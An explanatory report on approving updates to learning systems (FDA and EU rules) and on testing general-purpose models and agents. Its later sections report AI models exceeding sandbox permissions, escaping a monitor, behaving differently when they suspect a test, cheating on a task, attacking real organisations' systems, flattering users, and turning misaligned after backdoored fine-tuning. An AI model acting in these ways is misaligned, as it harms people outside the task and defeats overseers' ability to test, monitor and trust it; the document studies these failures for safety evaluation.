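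| Compare with all approved versions, limit bad approvals | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Compare with all approved versions, allow more risk after proven improvements | 1.9 | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Comparing updates with the latest version led to a loss of about 7 points on each measure. The last two rules prevent this by requiring an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far, including the best one. They also limit how often statistical errors let a bad update through. In the ten-update example, such a rule would limit the decline to 0.5 points, apart from those errors.

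Comparing updates only with the original version looks just as safe in the table, but it can allow an improved product to get worse again. In a second simulation, the original version scored about 70% on both measures, and the updates first improved, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The product ended at about 80% under the rules that compare with all approved versions, and comparing with the latest version worked equally well this time. Under the rule that compares only with the original, the product fell back to 75%, because that was still better than 70%.

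Refusing all updates can be far worse than either problem. When the simulated manufacturer retrained its model on steadily accumulating patient data, sensitivity rose from 57% to about 95% under every rule that allowed updates. It rose more slowly under the strict rules, averaging about 83% over the whole period, compared with 92% when every update was approved immediately.

The guarantees assume that patients and data sources stay much the same. In another simulation, where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the rule that limits bad approvals ended at about 63% on both measures, while the original version would have scored 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval rules for changing conditions. Feng and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, in which experts review the product thoroughly every couple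 of years and an automatic rule handles updates in between.

### The FDA's change control plans

Under the FDA's older approach, each significant update to a medical device needed its own review before release. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get a set of future changes approved in advance. The agency first outlined the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) reports that the FDA published a draft in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

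The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a modification protocol explaining how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. The guidance covers the agency's three main routes to market, from devices similar to existing ones to those that need the fullest review.

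*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, adds that the protocol must set its acceptance criteria in advance. This prevents a manufacturer from seeing the results and then deciding that a fall of two points is acceptable.

A plan like this for the train's detector might allow the team to retrain the same network on new pictures from the same line. The protocol could require a fresh test set, no flips from pass to fail in the must-pass scenes, and results in each condition within a fixed margin of the best version so far. The assessment would cover what happens if the detector gets worse in rare conditions and how its new outputs affect the braking software. A new camera or a higher speed would fall outside the plan.

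The FDA's plans have similar limits. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new application.

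Manufacturers have begun to use the plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA had authorised the tool's plan along with the original device. The retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the company also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any patient subgroup it checked.

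These conditions combine two of the rules that Feng and colleagues simulated. The original targets set a minimum that no series of updates can fall below, and the comparison with the previous version detects a sudden loss in one subgroup. But a subgroup could still decline gradually over several updates, as long as the overall figures stayed above the minimum. Comparing each subgroup with its best earlier result would prevent that.

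One update can show that the process can work, but not that it keeps patients safer over many updates. Harm from gradual degradation would also be hard to see in the FDA's records. *AEGIS* points out that the agency's adverse event database cannot capture such degradation because manufacturers do not have to report it as an event.

### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants and many medical devices. The provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment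 and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes, and that other changes, such as a new operating system or software architecture, may require a new assessment.

The EU AI Act's approach to permitted changes is close to the FDA's but much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define these changes. "The model may improve with new data" would be too vague to serve as a limit, but listing exact parameter values would defeat the purpose of learning.

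The exception's wording also fits continuous learning better than offline retraining. Schnurr considers it unclear how to treat a company that regularly retrains a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications, because the tool's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. An update covered by a plan declared in advance would probably not count as a substantial modification. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can, which assessors have reason to resist. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

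Under a separate rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A similar loop can arise with offline retraining. If the railway saves for labelling only the pictures in which the detector reported an obstacle, the people it missed never reach the training set, and each new version learns from data that leaves out the most important errors. Saving a random sample of all pictures as well would reduce the problem.

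The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including the rule on feedback loops. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product laws, such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 43, but an assessment under that article checks requirements that do not yet apply.

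Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly later. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Makers of older systems may therefore put off a useful update to avoid a full assessment, and people are likely to dispute whether retraining on new data is a significant design change.

Most of these provisions don't apply to the driverless train, because rail, aviation and road vehicles have their own EU laws and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly. In aviation, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. Those requirements cover feedback loops but don't include the exception for changes fixed in advance, which is in a different part of the Act, so aviation regulators would have to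 write their own.

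## General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model is a learning component that its developer releases without a fixed job. The best-known are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. The same model may draft a contract for one user and correct a program for another. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs, send email or place orders, and it can choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Developers usually freeze the model's parameters at release, as they do with the obstacle detector. But the detector's operating limits came from a particular railway line, and a model that accepts any text has no comparable setting to base its limits on.

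### Limits for a model with open-ended uses

Suppose a railway uses a language model to summarise maintenance reports. It can limit this use to German reports of at most 20 pages about brakes or doors, and require that no more than one summary in 1,000 omit a reported defect. Testers could check that requirement with 2,995 reports. But the company that trained the model probably didn't know about this use, and may not have tested the model on any maintenance reports. A mechanic can also type any other question into the model's text box, such as whether a worn brake pad will last another week, whereas an obstacle detector receives only what its camera captures.

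Limits on outputs are just as hard to write, because whether an output is a critical failure depends on who will act on it. "It can wait until Friday" is harmless in a short story but could be fatal if someone in a depot acts on it.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the sheer number of applications makes it intractable to evaluate the safety of a general model as such. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, built on an ODD with five categories:

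- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including those who label the data and those whom the data describe
- the "vector", or part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age or race
- assets, such as data and money

Assessors go through the combinations, list the hazards, and rate each one by severity and likelihood. They then add safeguards and rate the hazards again. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses more cancers in patients with darker skin because its training data under-represent them. This hazard gets the second-highest rating for both severity and likelihood.

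This is a good way to find hazards, but it is not yet an ODD that testers can measure coverage against. The sample lists for four of the categories, leaving out the vector, already give 17 × 8 × 19 × 7 = 18,088 combinations, counting all human overseer roles as one. The train's ODD has 1,280 combinations, each describing conditions a tester can reproduce, such as a distance of 60–90 metres at dusk. By contrast, "human health" covers everything from a question about a cold to a dose of chemotherapy.

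The other difficulty is likelihood, which Khlaaf treats as an open problem and leaves outside the paper's scope. The example band "occasional" runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten, so a model that answered a million questions of a given kind could cause between 1,000 and 100,000 harmful errors and keep the same rating.

An agent may also move between applications within one task. To arrange a repair, it might read email, order a part and change a timetable. Assessing each use separately could miss what happens when they combine. Khlaaf's approach seems right for a product with a narrow purpose, because the company selling it knows that purpose. But the developer of the underlying model needs limits that hold whatever the task.

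### Testing whether agents stay within their permissions

Developers can define an agent's operating limits by specifying which files it may open, which accounts it may use, which computers it may contact and how much it may spend. Testers can check a log to see whether the agent exceeded these limits, which is much simpler than judging whether an essay is harmful.

Testers put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach, then give it a task and record its actions. An easy task reveals little because the agent has no reason to exceed its limits. Tests are more informative when the permitted methods are slow or impossible and a prohibited action would complete the task. If no permitted method works, the agent should stop and report that.

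Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results of this kind in November 2026 with the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. The test used a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

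| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% is large, but the difference between the two newer models (3.1% and 3.3%) is almost meaningless, because reliably distinguishing those rates would take more than 100,000 independent scenarios per model. The 3.1% rate is also not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the scenarios were not a sample of customers' tasks and an agent in service should have a stronger sandbox around it. Still, at a 3.1% rate, an agent that met 50 independent situations like those in the test would have a 79% chance of exceeding its limits at least once.

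A different kind of test measures whether an agent could get past the boundary if it tried. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, ran one for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its researchers asked models to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

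The two tests suggest that Mythos 5.2 rarely oversteps its limits without being asked, but is better than its predecessors at overstepping them when asked. A railway that relied only on the 3.1% figure would be assuming that the model never receives such a request in service, for example through a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether agents misuse access they legitimately have. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the testers check whether it sabotages safety research. The test needs a more elaborate oracle, since a badly run experiment may be sabotage or a mistake.

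### When the model suspects a test

Language models can reason about why they are receiving an input, whereas an obstacle detector may respond differently to simulated images but does not reason about their purpose. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

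Considering the possibility is not the same as concluding that it is true, and neither matters if the model behaves the same way regardless. The problem is that testers usually can't tell whether it does. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its failure rate in those runs and r₂ its failure rate in the others. Then

measured failure rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂.

A model might fail 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers measure a failure rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, its failure rate there is about 9.6%, seven times as high. As with any distribution shift, more runs of the same test would not correct the estimate.

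Testers also cannot just discard the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test. Out of 1,000 runs, 40 would remain, and 40 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 7.2%, compared with 0.3% for the full thousand. The model may also suspect a test without writing it down. According to akulakov, a blogger who examined Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that model's internal signals indicated unspoken awareness of a test in about 29% of test sessions. When Anthropic suppressed those signals, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often.

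*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But because only one sentence differed between the two sets of runs, it is better evidence of cause and effect than a count of how often models mention tests.

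Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but Pogorelec reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic considers its real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. Anthropic also used another model to judge, from Mythos 5.2's internal values, whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the judge flagged this in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, yet Anthropic published little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair because, without the direction of the effect, a reader can't tell whether 3.1% is too low or too high.

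Outside testers have even less access to models. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that these testers need access to a model's internal numerical values so that they can detect when it recognizes a test without saying so, and repeat the test with that awareness suppressed. A forum comment by Ivanov notes that Apollo had already given test awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

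### Tests that reached real systems

Models can also be wrong about what is a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Each run was a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the exercises, which a partner company had built, left the connection open.

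In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model stopped after identifying the systems as real, but usually continued when investigators reran the episode from earlier points.

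The failures were hard to find even afterwards. Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. A second search, of 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had kept stating that their surroundings were simulated, but it later withdrew that reading. When investigators edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open internet connection explains how the damage reached real companies, but not why the model ignored the signs. Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had pursued goals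 beyond the exercise.

The company then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic questions how far the 30% figure applies to real systems. Belief in a simulation appears to have made behaviour worse here, whereas a mention of testing improved it in the Fable 5.2 experiment, so the same correction would not work for both results.

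One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled it into concluding that nothing real was at stake. It caught the other two incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. The company's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this type of behaviour.

UK AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in which the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reproduced the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack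 would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested, and a lower failure rate alone can't distinguish the two. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This seems sensible, because otherwise any failure could be dismissed if the model's reasoning included such a description.

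In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack, behavior that a test of a single agent could not have revealed.

Anthropic's pre-release audit had given no warning of behaviour this severe. The company had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. It also changed its overall judgement because the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The easiest precaution for anyone who runs such tests is to check from inside the sandbox, before every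 run, that nothing outside it can be reached.

### An update that passed its checks

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic model update. The update had done well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened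 the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Counting negative flips would have helped only if the test set included questions where flattery was the wrong answer. The user trial may even have been misleading, because people tend to like agreement. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions.

### Further training on a narrow task

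Customers often train a general model further on their own examples after the developer has finished testing it. This training can change the model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

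In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a security class, and the effect disappeared. The code itself was therefore not the cause, and the model had apparently learned something from the deception in the original examples. The team chose the eight questions partly because they brought out striking answers, and the rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

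In another version, the flawed code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the trained model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so almost any ordinary test set would have missed the change.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a standard set of everyday instructions. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from about 5% to about 32%. A customer who adapts a model to summarise maintenance reports therefore needs to repeat the safety tests as well as check the summaries.

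### Agents with a memory

An agent can change without any training. Many agents save notes about earlier tasks and retrieve them for later ones, which makes the agent as a whole an adaptive component even though its model is frozen.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding agent before and after it had accumulated a memory of its own work. On a set of requests for harmful programs, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The paper also describes how a customer-service agent might learn from its records that refunds earn high ratings, and begin to offer refunds nobody has asked for. The agent could draw this wrong conclusion even if every stored record were accurate.

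An agent that keeps records of past tasks can repeat the mistakes in them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when an agent retrieves a past task similar to the current one, it tends to produce a similar output. If the old output was wrong, the new one probably will be too, and the agent may then store it as another example. Adding and deleting records selectively improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points compared with keeping everything.

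*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user generally made it more likely to agree with that user. The increase varied between models and was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A sycophancy test that starts with an empty memory, as most tests do, would have missed this effect.

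Testers can save copies of an agent's memory after a day, a month and a year of realistic work, and run the same boundary tests with each copy. If the failure rate rises, they can limit what the agent stores or clear its memory at intervals. But thousands of users will produce different memories, and testers can try only a few.
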